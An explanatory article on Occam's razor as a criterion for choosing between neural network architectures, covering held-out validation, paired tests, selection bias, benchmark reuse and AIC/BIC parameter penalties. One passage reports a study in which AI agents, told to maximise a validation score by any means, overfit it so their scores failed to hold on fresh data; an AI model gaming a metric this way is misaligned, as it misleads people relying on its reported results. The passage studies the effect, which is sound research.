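# Occam's razor as a criterion for choosing between neural network architectures

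## What is being chosen, and what the razor could mean

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of two competing hypotheses, other things being equal. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century Franciscan friar. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trace the familiar wording, "Entities are not to be multiplied without necessity", to a 1639 commentary by another Franciscan, John Punch.

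In machine learning, Occam's razor can be applied when someone has trained several neural networks of different sizes on the same data, they perform about equally well, and one must be chosen for use. Applying the razor means choosing the simplest network, but simplicity can be measured in several ways. The simplest network could be the one with the fewest adjustable numbers, the one that allows the shortest description of the data, the one that uses the least of its flexibility, or the one that scores highest on a Bayesian measure that averages over settings of the adjustable numbers. These measures can lead to different choices.

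### Architectures, parameters and training

Classification means giving each input one label from a fixed list. A standard dataset for this is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and ships. An image classifier is a function from images to labels. A neural network computes such a function in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

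A network's architecture is how many layers it has, how many units are in each, and which units connect to which. A person chooses it before training. Training then adjusts the parameters, which are the weights and biases. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, the smallest ordinary architecture connects all 784 pixels directly to ten output units and has 7,850 parameters. Adding two intermediate layers of 128 units each raises the count to 118,282.

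An architecture is a family of classifiers, one for each setting of its parameters, and training picks out one member. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, stress that "simple" can describe the family or the member, and that a small family can consist entirely of complicated classifiers. The relevant property of the family is its capacity, meaning how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary labels. Capacity usually grows with the number of parameters, but they give a case where it does not depend on that number. The sine curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, yet any number of points can be placed so that, for each possible labelling, some value of α fits it.

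Training starts from random parameter values. A program runs a batch of labelled images through the network, then computes a loss (a number that is high when the answers are bad) and its derivative with respect to every parameter. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with the next batch, usually for many passes over the data. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the batches are random. Its result depends on the starting point. Mingard and colleagues trained one architecture from 1,000 random starts on the same 64 examples and got many different classifiers, all correct on every training example.

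The usual loss for classification is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693 nats (exactly one bit), and 0.01 gives 4.6 nats, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A classifier that ignores the image and gives each of ten classes a probability of one tenth always has a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Students writing their first classifier use this figure to check their code. In notebook.community's *Softmax exercise*, a ten-class classifier with tiny random weights and no training has a loss of 2.326.

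### Fit and generalization

Training aims for a low error on new images, and a low loss on the training images is only a means to that. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. Relating the two errors requires an assumption about where the new images come from. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* states the usual one, that training images and new images are drawn independently from the same source.

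A network underfits when its error is similarly high on training data and new data, usually because its family contains no classifier that captures the pattern. It overfits when its error is far lower on training data than on new data, because it has fitted chance features of the training sample along with the pattern.

The textbook Deep Learning with Python demonstrates both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network with 7,850 parameters could not overfit, and its loss on digits outside the training set settled at 0.26. A network with two intermediate layers of 128 units began to overfit after eight passes over the data, and one with three intermediate layers of 2,048 units, about ten million parameters, did so right away. The same chapter describes a network with one intermediate layer of 512 units trained on shuffled labels, which have nothing to do with the images. Its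 training loss falls anyway, but its loss on other digits does not improve, so a good fit to the training data does not prove that there was a pattern to find.

The razor seems to favor small networks, and Deep Learning with Python recommends shrinking a network as the simplest way to reduce overfitting, but experience with large networks makes this advice less safe. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* points out that in image recognition and text classification, the candidate networks can often all interpolate, meaning that they fit every training label perfectly. Adding layers or units to a network that already interpolates often lowers its error on new data further. When classifiers all fit the training data perfectly, something other than fit must lead the learning method to one rather than another, and this is called the method's inductive bias.

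### What it means to solve the same problem

Since training error is a poor guide, practitioners keep some labelled examples out of training and split them into two sets. They use the validation set to choose between networks, and the test set once, to estimate the chosen network's error. They need both because every choice made on the validation set leaks some information about those particular images into the result. One choice leaks very little, but after dozens of rounds of adjusting the architecture and rechecking the validation error, the winner's validation error will be lower than its error on new images. Measuring the gap requires images that played no part in the choice.

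For the purposes of the razor, two networks "solve the same problem" when they perform the same task and their held-out errors are too close for the available data to separate. This depends on the evidence as well as the networks, since a larger held-out set might separate them. Two networks that meet this definition may still behave differently, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

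In this invented example, the choice is between three networks for a task with ten equally frequent classes, 50,000 training images and 5,000 validation images.

| Invented example | Parameters | Training loss per image | Training loss in all | Validation error | Validation images wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 60,000 | 0.10 nats | 5,000 nats | 14.0% | 700 |
| Middle network | 270,000 | 0.02 nats | 1,000 nats | 6.4% | 320 |
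| Large network | 11,000,000 | 0.001 nats | 50 nats | 6.0% | 300 |
| Guessing | none | 2.303 nats | 115,129 nats | 90% (expected) | 4,500 (expected) |

The last row is the baseline, guessing, which has a loss of 2.303 nats per image. Over 50,000 images, that adds up to 115,129 nats, or 166,096 bits. All three invented networks remove most of that loss, and each has more parameters than there are training images.

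The invented middle and large networks are the pair that may solve the same problem. Their error counts differ by only 20 on 5,000 validation images, which could be due to chance. The small network makes 380 more mistakes than the middle one, too large a gap to be chance. It stays in the comparison because several measures of simplicity weigh fit against size, and one that penalizes size heavily enough could still rank it first.

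The training losses also allow a rough check on overfitting. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to the total training loss. The invented large network's total is 50 nats, or about 72 bits, so it misclassifies at most 72 of its 50,000 training images. It nearly interpolates its training data, and nearly all of its 6.0% validation error is generalization gap. By the classical rule of thumb, this is a warning sign, but no network in the table has a lower validation error.

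### Three readings of the razor

"Take the simplest" could be advice about prediction, description or convenience. People who cite the razor often do not say which they mean, and each reading needs different support.

On the predictive reading, if two networks fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will make fewer errors on new data. This is an empirical claim, and it can be false for a given task and measure of simplicity. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos attacked it in a 1999 review, arguing, as Mingard and colleagues summarise him, that equal error on the training set gives no reason in advance to expect the simpler model to do better on unseen data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a preference for simplicity as a means to reliable prediction, without assuming that the truth is simple.

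It matters which errors are equal. The predictive reading is a forecast of how networks that tie on the training data will differ on new data, and a validation set already measures much of that difference. In the invented example, the large network made slightly fewer mistakes than the middle one. Someone who believes the predictive reading may still choose the middle network, because a difference of 20 images is weak evidence and simplicity is further evidence. The choice then depends on that belief, which needs support from evidence other than these 5,000 images.

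The compression reading concerns the data already in hand. The simpler network is the better explanation because it gives a shorter account of the labels, counting the description of both the network and the labels it gets wrong. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) draws a similar line between "inductive" and "descriptive" versions of the razor. A short description may also predict well, but that is a separate claim, which someone who only wants a compact account of 50,000 labels does not need. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of simplicity in a theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls elegance (few and concise principles) and parsimony (few kinds of things in the world). The compression reading is about elegance, because a network's weights are part of a description, and using fewer of them does not imply that the world contains fewer things.

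However, a description's length depends on the language used. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to appeals to the razor because "simplicity" is too vague to guide a decision. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the objection more precise by pointing out that a hypothesis that is short in one encoding can be long in another, so "prefer the simpler model" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the encoding. This problem is manageable under the compression reading, because one can write down the code and count the bits, though the result depends on both the network and the code. The predictive reading is harder to justify, because one must also explain why brevity in that particular code should go with accuracy.

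On the practical reading, the reason to choose the simpler network is that it needs less storage and computation and is easier to inspect. The invented middle network has about one fortieth of the large one's parameters. Someone who chooses it for that reason is expressing a preference and need not believe that small networks predict better. Domingos accepted this version of the razor, agreeing that interpretability or lower computational demands can be a good reason to take the simpler of two models with the same error on new data. The practical reading does require that the two networks really have the same error on new data, or that the saving is worth the lost accuracy.

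The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between the razor as a rule about what to believe and as a rule about what to adopt for working purposes. A person can consistently adopt the middle network in the invented example while believing that the large one is probably a little more accurate. But the middle network's low running cost is not evidence about its accuracy.

### The order of the criteria

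Held-out error comes first, because a clear difference there leaves no tie to break. If the networks are close, the measure of simplicity that is simplest to compute is the parameter count, which can be read off the architecture and turned into a penalty on the fit. The count doesn't depend on what training did with the parameters, so other measures, of effective complexity, estimate how much of its nominal flexibility the trained network uses. Description length, the next criterion, combines fit and complexity in the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the network, either by sending the weights first or by predicting the labels in sequence. The last criterion, Bayesian evidence, is the probability that an architecture gives to the training labels, averaged over its possible weight settings in proportion to how plausible each was before training.

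## Comparing networks on held-out data

Most people choose between trained networks by held-out validation. Each network labels images it did not train on, and the one with the fewest mistakes is chosen. This method does not consider simplicity, so Occam's razor matters only if the networks tie. Telling whether they tie takes some care, because the number of mistakes a network makes depends on luck as well as quality.

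### The procedure

A fair comparison of architectures takes five steps.

1. Split the labelled images at random into training, validation and test sets before training anything. Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, warns that held-out examples must be representative of the cases the network will have to handle.
2. Tune every architecture with the same budget. Training has settings of its own, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each step). Try the same number of settings for each architecture, say 30, and keep the one with the lowest validation error.
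3. Train each architecture several times with its best settings, from different random starting values. Programmers call these repeats "seeds", after the number that starts the random generator.
4. Compare the results on the same validation images.
5. Measure the chosen network's error on the test set, once, and report that figure.

Equal tuning budgets matter because tuning can improve performance more than a change of design. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which an ordinary baseline beat several specialized methods after just three settings were tuned.

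An experiment with eight image architectures shows why comparisons need several seeds. Each architecture had 30 runs on CIFAR-10, each with a new random split of the data and 30 random settings. Each architecture's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.29 percentage points. A 56-layer network averaged 93.74%, and a 44-layer network of the same design 93.61%. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the shallower network would win more than a third of comparisons based on one run each. Even with 30 runs each, the gap of 0.13 points is only about 1.9 times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate).

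Training with many seeds takes a lot of compute, but a subset of the data may be enough to compare architectures. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained a range of architectures on subsets of standard datasets, from a few examples per class up to the full set. They used up to 30 seeds for each, and found no pair of large architectures whose order clearly reversed as the training set grew. The gap between two architectures was often wider on a medium-sized subset than on all the data, so comparing them on a subset could free compute for more seeds. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, training on 128,000 images took four to seven times fewer steps. The stable ranking is a conjecture, though, and it covers only networks so large that doubling their size brings no noticeable gain, which excludes the invented small network.

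### Cross-validation

A single split keeps the validation images out of training and tests every network on one fairly small sample. K-fold cross-validation divides the labelled data into k equal parts and trains each network k times, each time leaving out one part and measuring the error on it. The average of the k errors is the estimate of the network's error. Every example is held out once and used for training k − 1 times. Ten is a popular choice for k. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k to the number of examples, but Sarle warns that it may do badly when the measure is a count of mistakes.

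In the invented example, ten-fold cross-validation could pool the 50,000 training images and 5,000 validation images and split them into ten parts of 5,500. Each architecture would then have 55,000 held-out predictions instead of 5,000, which would reduce the chance error by a factor of about 3.3 (the square root of 11). However, this would require ten times as much training. Tuning three architectures with 30 settings each and then training each with five seeds takes 105 runs with the original split and 1,050 with cross-validation.

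Cross-validation is worth the extra training runs when data are scarce and training takes little compute. Sarle calls it "markedly superior for small data sets". In *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, Moody (1994) thought that a single held-out set was practical only when the dataset is very large or new data are cheap. Many image datasets now meet that condition. Labelling another 5,000 images may also cost less than 945 extra training runs.

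Unlike simpler models, a neural network retrained from a new random start can turn out quite different, so the average over folds does not describe any particular network. Moody addressed this by training once on all the data and starting every fold from the resulting weights. This is risky for a network like the invented large one, which has memorized nearly all its training labels, because the starting weights would already contain information about the images left out. Someone choosing between architectures can use random starts, because they want to know each architecture's average over starts.

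### When two networks are tied

The invented middle network makes 320 mistakes on the 5,000 validation images and the large one makes 300. To judge that gap, it helps to know which images each network gets wrong. Suppose they break down like this:

| Invented example | Large network right | Large network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Middle network right | 4,590 | 90 |
| Middle network wrong | 110 | 210 |

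Only the images that exactly one network classifies correctly help show which network is better. There are 200 of these, and the large network is right on 110 and the small network on 90. If the networks were equally accurate, each of the 200 would be equally likely to favor either one, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 images (0.28 percentage points of error). The observed difference is 20 images (0.4 points), so z, the difference divided by its standard deviation, is 1.41. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time. The usual 5% test requires a z of 1.96, so the difference is not statistically significant.

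Statisticians call this a paired comparison, and the pairing matters. If the two networks had labelled separate sets of 5,000 images, the standard error would be 0.48 points and z only 0.83. If they had instead labelled the same images but disagreed on just 60, split 40 to 20 in the large network's favour, their error rates would be unchanged but z would be 2.58, which would favour the large network. The chooser therefore needs to save each network's answer to each image, because the error rates alone are not enough to tell whether the networks are tied.

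Another common method is the one-standard-error rule, which is to choose the simplest network whose validation error is no more than one standard error above the lowest. The large network has the lowest error, 6.0%, with a standard error of 0.34 points, so the limit is 6.34%. The middle network's error of 6.4% is just above the limit, so the two are not tied under this rule and the large network is chosen.

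The two methods disagree because the gap of 20 images falls between the largest gaps they count as a tie, which on these figures are 16 images for the one-standard-error rule and 27 for the paired test. Occam's razor cannot be used to choose between these thresholds, because it applies only to networks that are already tied. Whoever is choosing the network has to set a threshold first, preferably before seeing the results, since anyone who sets it afterwards can pick the one that favors the network they already wanted.

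The threshold could also be practical: someone might accept the much smaller middle network if it loses no more than half a point of accuracy. The paired test found no significant difference between the two networks, but this does not show that they are equally good or that the middle network meets the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the large network's advantage runs from −0.15 to 0.95 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage and with an advantage of almost a full point.

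If the rates of error and disagreement stayed the same, about 9,600 validation images would be enough to break the tie, since a gap of 0.4 points would then pass the 5% test. Separating the hypothetical small network from the middle one doesn't require more data, because the gap between them would be almost 12 standard errors even if they never failed on the same image.

The standard error of 0.28 points reflects the choice of validation images but not the variation between training seeds. That is enough for choosing which of these two trained networks to use as it is. Showing that one architecture is better than the other requires training each with several seeds, and the variation between seeds adds to the uncertainty. The physicist David MacKay considered the noise in test error a reason to look at Bayesian evidence as well.

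### Why the winner looks too good

The lowest of several validation errors tends to underestimate that network's true error. Suppose 20 networks all have a true error of 6.0%, and each one's validation error has a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. If the validation errors are independent, the lowest will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 0.6 points, below the true error. The network with the lowest validation error will therefore seem to have an error of about 5.4%.

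Real networks tend to fail on the same images, which makes the bias smaller. If every pair of the 20 disagreed as often as the invented middle and large networks do, the bias would be about 0.37 points. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites an argument by Horia Mania and colleagues that this overlap in errors is one reason heavily used benchmarks have stayed informative.

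This selection optimism is why the test set is kept untouched, and it is one reason to give architectures equal tuning budgets. If someone tries 20 versions of one architecture and only one of another, the first gets an advantage from selection alone that could exceed the 0.4 points in the invented example.

The bias would be harmless if it only inflated the winner's score, but it can also change which model wins. The standard demonstration is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They tested two versions of a kernel classifier, which labels a new example by its similarity to the training examples, on 13 small datasets. One version had a single setting for how quickly similarity falls off with distance, and the other had a separate setting for each input feature. The flexible version can match the simple one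 by making all its settings equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse.

Cawley and Talbot tuned both versions by leave-one-out cross-validation. The flexible version got the better cross-validation score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but on 8 of those 11 it had the higher test error. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. The flexible version had so many settings to adjust that tuning them fitted chance patterns in the sample. The simple version had an advantage because it had few settings to tune against held-out data, but a network with many parameters can also have few such settings. The effect is also likely to be much smaller with thousands of validation images than with 170 examples in total.

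Cross-validation can mislead when the tuning happens outside it. Some researchers tune once on all their data and then run cross-validation with the settings fixed. In the same paper, Cawley and Talbot found that this made the error look too low on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, and that the bias was often as large as the differences between competing methods. Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by repeating the whole tuning within each fold, using only that fold's training data.

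### Reusing the same test set

Researchers have compared networks on the same public test sets for years, often adjusting their designs after seeing the scores. In principle, this turns a test set into a validation set, and published scores should overstate how well the networks perform on new data. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested existing networks on them (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

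When Recht and colleagues tested existing networks on new test sets, accuracy fell by roughly 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the networks hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old test images, the newest networks should have gained the least on new images, but they gained the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could not rule out that reusing the old test sets had inflated every network's score by about the same amount, but that would not affect a choice between networks.

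More recently, Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation directly. In the experiments described above, they chose each architecture's settings twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy raised the reported CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, which is less than the variation between runs. They repeated this on four other benchmarks, for a total of 36,000 trained models. Both methods ranked the eight architectures identically on three of the five benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal architectures swapped places.

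However, the comparison must treat every architecture the same way. When only one architecture at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival they would otherwise have trailed. The tuning also tried settings at random, so a person who studies each score before choosing the next design might overfit more. The CIFAR-10 architectures were too far apart in performance for tuning to reorder them.

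Held-out data offers less reassurance when networks are judged on several scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) analyses leaderboards that users can re-rank by changing the weight of each criterion. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, the test set must, in the worst case, grow with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

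Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They submitted thousands of random combinations of two models and used the leaderboard's feedback to build a final entry. When the leaderboard revealed the scores of every entry that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria, the final entry came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials. When it revealed only new records on a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary work. Someone comparing three networks can sensibly guard against it by choosing one deciding score in advance, rather than searching ten per-class error rates for a reason to prefer one network.

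### Does validation need a notion of simplicity?

Validation can look like a way of doing without the razor, since it compares networks without asking how simple they are. The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose someone fixes m candidate networks before looking at n validation images. By a standard bound that Bertran and colleagues build on, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate's validation error is within

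√( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

of its true error. With 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1.9 points for one candidate, 2.6 points for 20 and 4.2 points for a million. These are guarantees for the worst case, so they are much wider than the typical errors above. The number of parameters appears nowhere in the formula. A network with 11 million parameters gets exactly the same guarantee as one with 60,000.

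The bound does depend on the number of candidates, m, and this brings back a kind of simplicity. People usually decide what to try next after seeing the last score, so they can't list their candidates in advance. The bound still holds if m counts every candidate that the search could have ended with. If b bits are enough to describe the final choice in a code fixed beforehand, there are at most 2^b of these. A short description might give the architecture, the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data, which anyone with that data could use to produce a network. Only the description has to be short, however many weights the network has.

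Bertran and colleagues tested whether good recipes are this short. An AI agent searched for good models on eight datasets, using scores from a validation set. A second agent then received the training data and a summary of the winning approach, at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but not the validation set. At 38 of 41 points in the searches, the second agent's model came within 5% of the first agent's validation score or beat it. In another experiment, they let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data, and in all 38 cases a second agent with a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the validation score.

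This is good evidence that ordinary searches end in short recipes, and it helps explain why reuse has done so little damage. But 32 tokens are enough only because the second agent already has extensive knowledge of machine learning.

Holding out more of the data can also favour small models, because flexible models need more data to fit well. Sarle reports results by the statistician Jun Shao on choosing inputs for linear models. With enough data, leave-one-out cross-validation makes the same choices as AIC, a criterion that adds a fixed penalty for each parameter. Holding out most of the data makes the same choices as BIC, which has a heavier penalty. For 50,000 examples, Shao's formula would mean training on about 5,100 and holding out the rest. These results do not carry over directly to neural networks, and the stable rankings that Bornschein and colleagues found suggest that the split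 matters less when comparing large networks.

Validation does not require a measure of a network's simplicity, but it does require other assumptions, mainly the usual one that validation images and later images come independently from the same source. This assumption is fragile. Even the best network scored more than 10 points lower on the new ImageNet test set, despite a careful attempt to copy the original source. Networks that perform equally well on validation data can also perform differently when the data change.

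The held-out set must also be large enough to detect the gap between the networks. If two networks disagree on 4% of images, as the middle and large networks in the invented example do, a gap of 0.4 points needs about 9,600 images to be significant at the 5% level, and a gap of 0.1 points needs about 154,000. Few people will label that many images to choose between two networks, so networks separated by a small gap usually remain tied.

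## Penalising the number of parameters

When two networks do equally well in validation, the easiest measure of simplicity to use is the number of parameters. The classical method adds to each network's training loss a penalty that grows with this number, then picks the network with the lowest total. It needs no held-out data or retraining, which was especially important when data and computing were scarce. Moody counted the layouts that someone might otherwise have to compare. A network with ten inputs and one intermediate layer of twelve units has 145 parameters, and each can be kept or deleted, which gives 2^145 possible layouts, or about 4 × 10^43.

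### Three formulas

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion, AIC, is

AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

where k is the number of parameters and ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the trained network gives to all the training labels together. Since −ℓ is the total training loss, half the AIC is the training loss in nats plus one nat per parameter.

The penalty estimates how much lower the network's loss is on the training sample than on new data. Training fits chance features of the sample, so compared with the best possible parameters, the trained ones have a total loss about half a nat per parameter lower on that sample and about half a nat per parameter higher on a new sample of equal size. The gap between the two samples is therefore about one nat per parameter, and half the AIC divided by the number of training examples estimates the log loss per example on new data. For small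 samples, statisticians use a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC, where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples.

The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, is

BIC = −2ℓ + k ln n

so half the BIC is the training loss plus ½ ln n nats per parameter. It approximates minus the logarithm of the Bayesian evidence, which averages over a prior (how plausible each weight setting was before training). With n examples, the data typically narrow each parameter to a range about 1/√n as wide as the prior allowed. Only that fraction of the prior settings fits well, and averaging over the others costs ln √n, or ½ ln n, nats. BIC has the heavier penalty from eight examples upward. As Rahmouni (2026), in *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models*, explains, AIC aims at accurate prediction and BIC at identifying the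 true model.

The mathematician Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation penalises capacity instead. Arrange the candidate architectures as N classes of classifiers in order of capacity, and choose the classifier h that minimises

(training error of h) + ε_i(n, δ/N)

where i is the first class that contains h. The penalty ε_i is a bound on the difference between training error and true error. With probability at least 1 − δ/N, it holds for every classifier in class i at once. With three architectures and δ = 0.05, each bound may fail with a probability of at most 1.7%. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a network's capacity is related to its number of weights, but is hard to determine exactly for deep networks. The bound needs only the usual assumption of independent examples from one source.

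AIC and BIC rest on stronger assumptions. The first is that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, so that there are many examples per parameter. The second is that one setting of the parameters fits best, and the third is that the loss rises in every direction away from it. Statisticians express the third assumption by requiring the Fisher information matrix to be invertible. This matrix records how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters, and it is invertible when every small change in the parameters changes the predictions.

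### What the penalties select in the example

With 50,000 training images, ½ ln n is 5.41, so BIC adds 5.41 nats per parameter.

| Invented example | Parameters | Training loss (nats) | Half the AIC | Half the BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 60,000 | 5,000 | 65,000 | 329,600 |
| Middle network | 270,000 | 1,000 | 271,000 | 1,461,700 |
| Large network | 11,000,000 | 50 | 11,000,050 | 59,508,800 |
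| Guessing | none | 115,129 | 115,129 | 115,129 |

In the invented example, AIC selects the small network, which makes 380 more mistakes than the middle one on the 5,000 validation images. AIC ranks guessing second, and BIC ranks it above all three networks.

Guessing has a total log loss of 115,129 nats, so a network with more parameters than that scores worse than guessing on AIC even if it predicts every label correctly with certainty. On BIC the limit is about 21,300 parameters. The middle and large networks therefore had too many parameters to beat guessing, however well they were trained.

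Half the AIC is also a forecast of the loss on new images, so it can be checked. Dividing it by 50,000 gives 1.3 nats per image for the small network, 5.4 for the middle one and 220 for the large one. The last figure is almost a hundred times the loss from guessing, yet the large network labels 94% of the validation images correctly. AICc does no better, because the denominator of its correction term becomes negative when there are more parameters than examples. For the small network the correction is about −720,000, which turns the penalty into a reward.

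### Why networks break the formulas

Another problem, besides the shortage of data, is that networks have no single best parameter setting. The digit classifier, for example, has two intermediate layers of 128 units and 118,282 parameters. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters but not the classifier. The units in each layer can be ordered in 128! ways, or about 4 × 10^215.

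These reorderings are separate points, and the loss could still rise in every direction around each of them. Rescaling is a bigger problem for the formulas, because it can change the weights continuously without changing the loss. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. If the digit classifier uses these units, it has 256 directions in which the loss stays constant, one for each unit in the intermediate layers.

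That is still a tiny share of 118,282 parameters. Redundant units can add many more flat directions, as a small example from Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, illustrates. Their network has one intermediate unit and four parameters:

f(x) = γ + δσ(α + βx)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the right answer is always ½. Then γ = ½ and δ = 0 fit perfectly, and α and β can take any values at all. The same thing happens in a larger network with a unit it doesn't need: once the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights are free. The formulas count these parameters at full price.

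The classical justification of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires inverting the Fisher information matrix. According to *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (2008), this matrix is not invertible when a network has too many units. This is a problem because people most want to use BIC in comparisons that include such a network. If the weights must stay within fixed bounds, however, BIC still selects the right number of units as the amount of data grows.

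Trained networks also have many nearly flat directions. Chatterjee and Sudijono summarise work finding that most eigenvalues of a deep network's Fisher information matrix (its strengths in different directions) are close to zero and a few are extremely large.

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues observe that someone who followed BIC would almost never choose a deep network. They call this use of BIC a "serious mathematical error" because the approximation behind it does not apply to deep networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe derived a replacement, the training loss plus λ ln n. λ is k/2 for models that meet the classical conditions, but can be much smaller for networks. In the simplest cases, 2λ is the number of directions in which changing the parameters alters the predictions.

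The invented networks could beat guessing on this formula if 2λ were below about 20,400 for the small one (34% of its parameter count), 21,100 for the middle one (8%) and 21,300 for the large one (0.2%). These thresholds assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly, which nobody can guarantee for photographs, but they show how much the ranking depends on replacing k with something smaller.

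### Where a parameter penalty works

Penalties have worked better for small networks with plenty of data per parameter. In the early 1990s, Moody and Utans, in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, predicted the credit ratings of 196 firms from ten financial ratios. They trained networks with 2 to 11 hidden units and scored each by its squared training error multiplied by (1 + 2k/n), a criterion related to AIC. Both this score and the error in five-fold cross-validation, which requires extra training, were lowest at three units, or 37 parameters.

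The formula was less good at forecasting the size of the error. It predicts a typical error of 1.55 rating steps on new firms for the three-unit network, whose typical training error was 1.32, but cross-validation gave 1.81. Moody and Utans then pruned the network to 27 parameters, which lowered the cross-validation error to 1.70. They used cross-validation to decide what to prune, so part of that gain may be selection bias. The pruned network got 58 ratings exactly right in cross-validation, up from 56 before pruning.

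*A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (McInerney and Burke, 2022) uses BIC to choose the inputs and the number of units for networks that predict a number and have one intermediate layer. The procedure starts with every input, picks the number of units with the lowest BIC, and drops inputs one at a time for as long as BIC falls. It then alternates between small changes to the number of units and to the set of inputs. It trains each candidate network from several random sets of initial weights, because a single start can end in a poor fit.

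To test it, they generated data from a known network with three useful inputs, three units and 16 parameters, then added ten useless inputs. They ran the search 1,000 times at each of three sample sizes, using BIC, AIC or the error on an additional validation set a fifth the size of the training set.

| Criterion | Examples | True layout found | Median parameters | Median squared error on new data |
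|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 250 | 43% | 16 | 0.86 |
| BIC | 500 | 85% | 16 | 0.53 |
| BIC | 1,000 | 99% | 16 | 0.56 |
| AIC | 250 | 0% | 144 | 2.29 |
| AIC | 500 | 0% | 144 | 1.03 |
| AIC | 1,000 | 0% | 141 | 0.76 |
| Validation error | 250 | 1% | 27 | 1.30 |
| Validation error | 500 | 0% | 37 | 0.57 |
| Validation error | 1,000 | 0% | 34 | 0.57 |

BIC is far better than validation at recovering the layout. Its advantage in prediction is large with 250 examples but almost gone with 1,000, when the networks chosen by validation have twice as many parameters as those chosen by BIC and nearly the same error. These results are a strong reason to use BIC in this setting to find out which inputs matter, but a weaker reason to use it only for prediction.

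The simulation gave BIC an advantage because the true network was among the candidates. When McInerney and Burke generated data from an equation that was not a network, the search found the right inputs in 2%, 50% and 93% of runs as the sample grew from 250 to 1,000. On data from 625 Airbnb listings in part of Dublin, the search chose a network with 11 parameters to predict the logarithm of the price. Its squared error on held-out listings was 0.25, against 0.48 for a network with all nine inputs, ten units and 111 parameters.

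Contrary to what the argument from redundancy suggests, the search got worse when they replaced k in the BIC penalty with either of two estimates of the number of parameters the network effectively uses. In a simplified simulation with 1,000 examples, the search found the true layout in 98% of runs with the plain count, but in only 2% and 1% with the two estimates. A redundant unit adds little to the effective number, so a penalty based on that number does little to remove it. The plain count penalises redundant units more heavily, which helps if the aim is to remove them.

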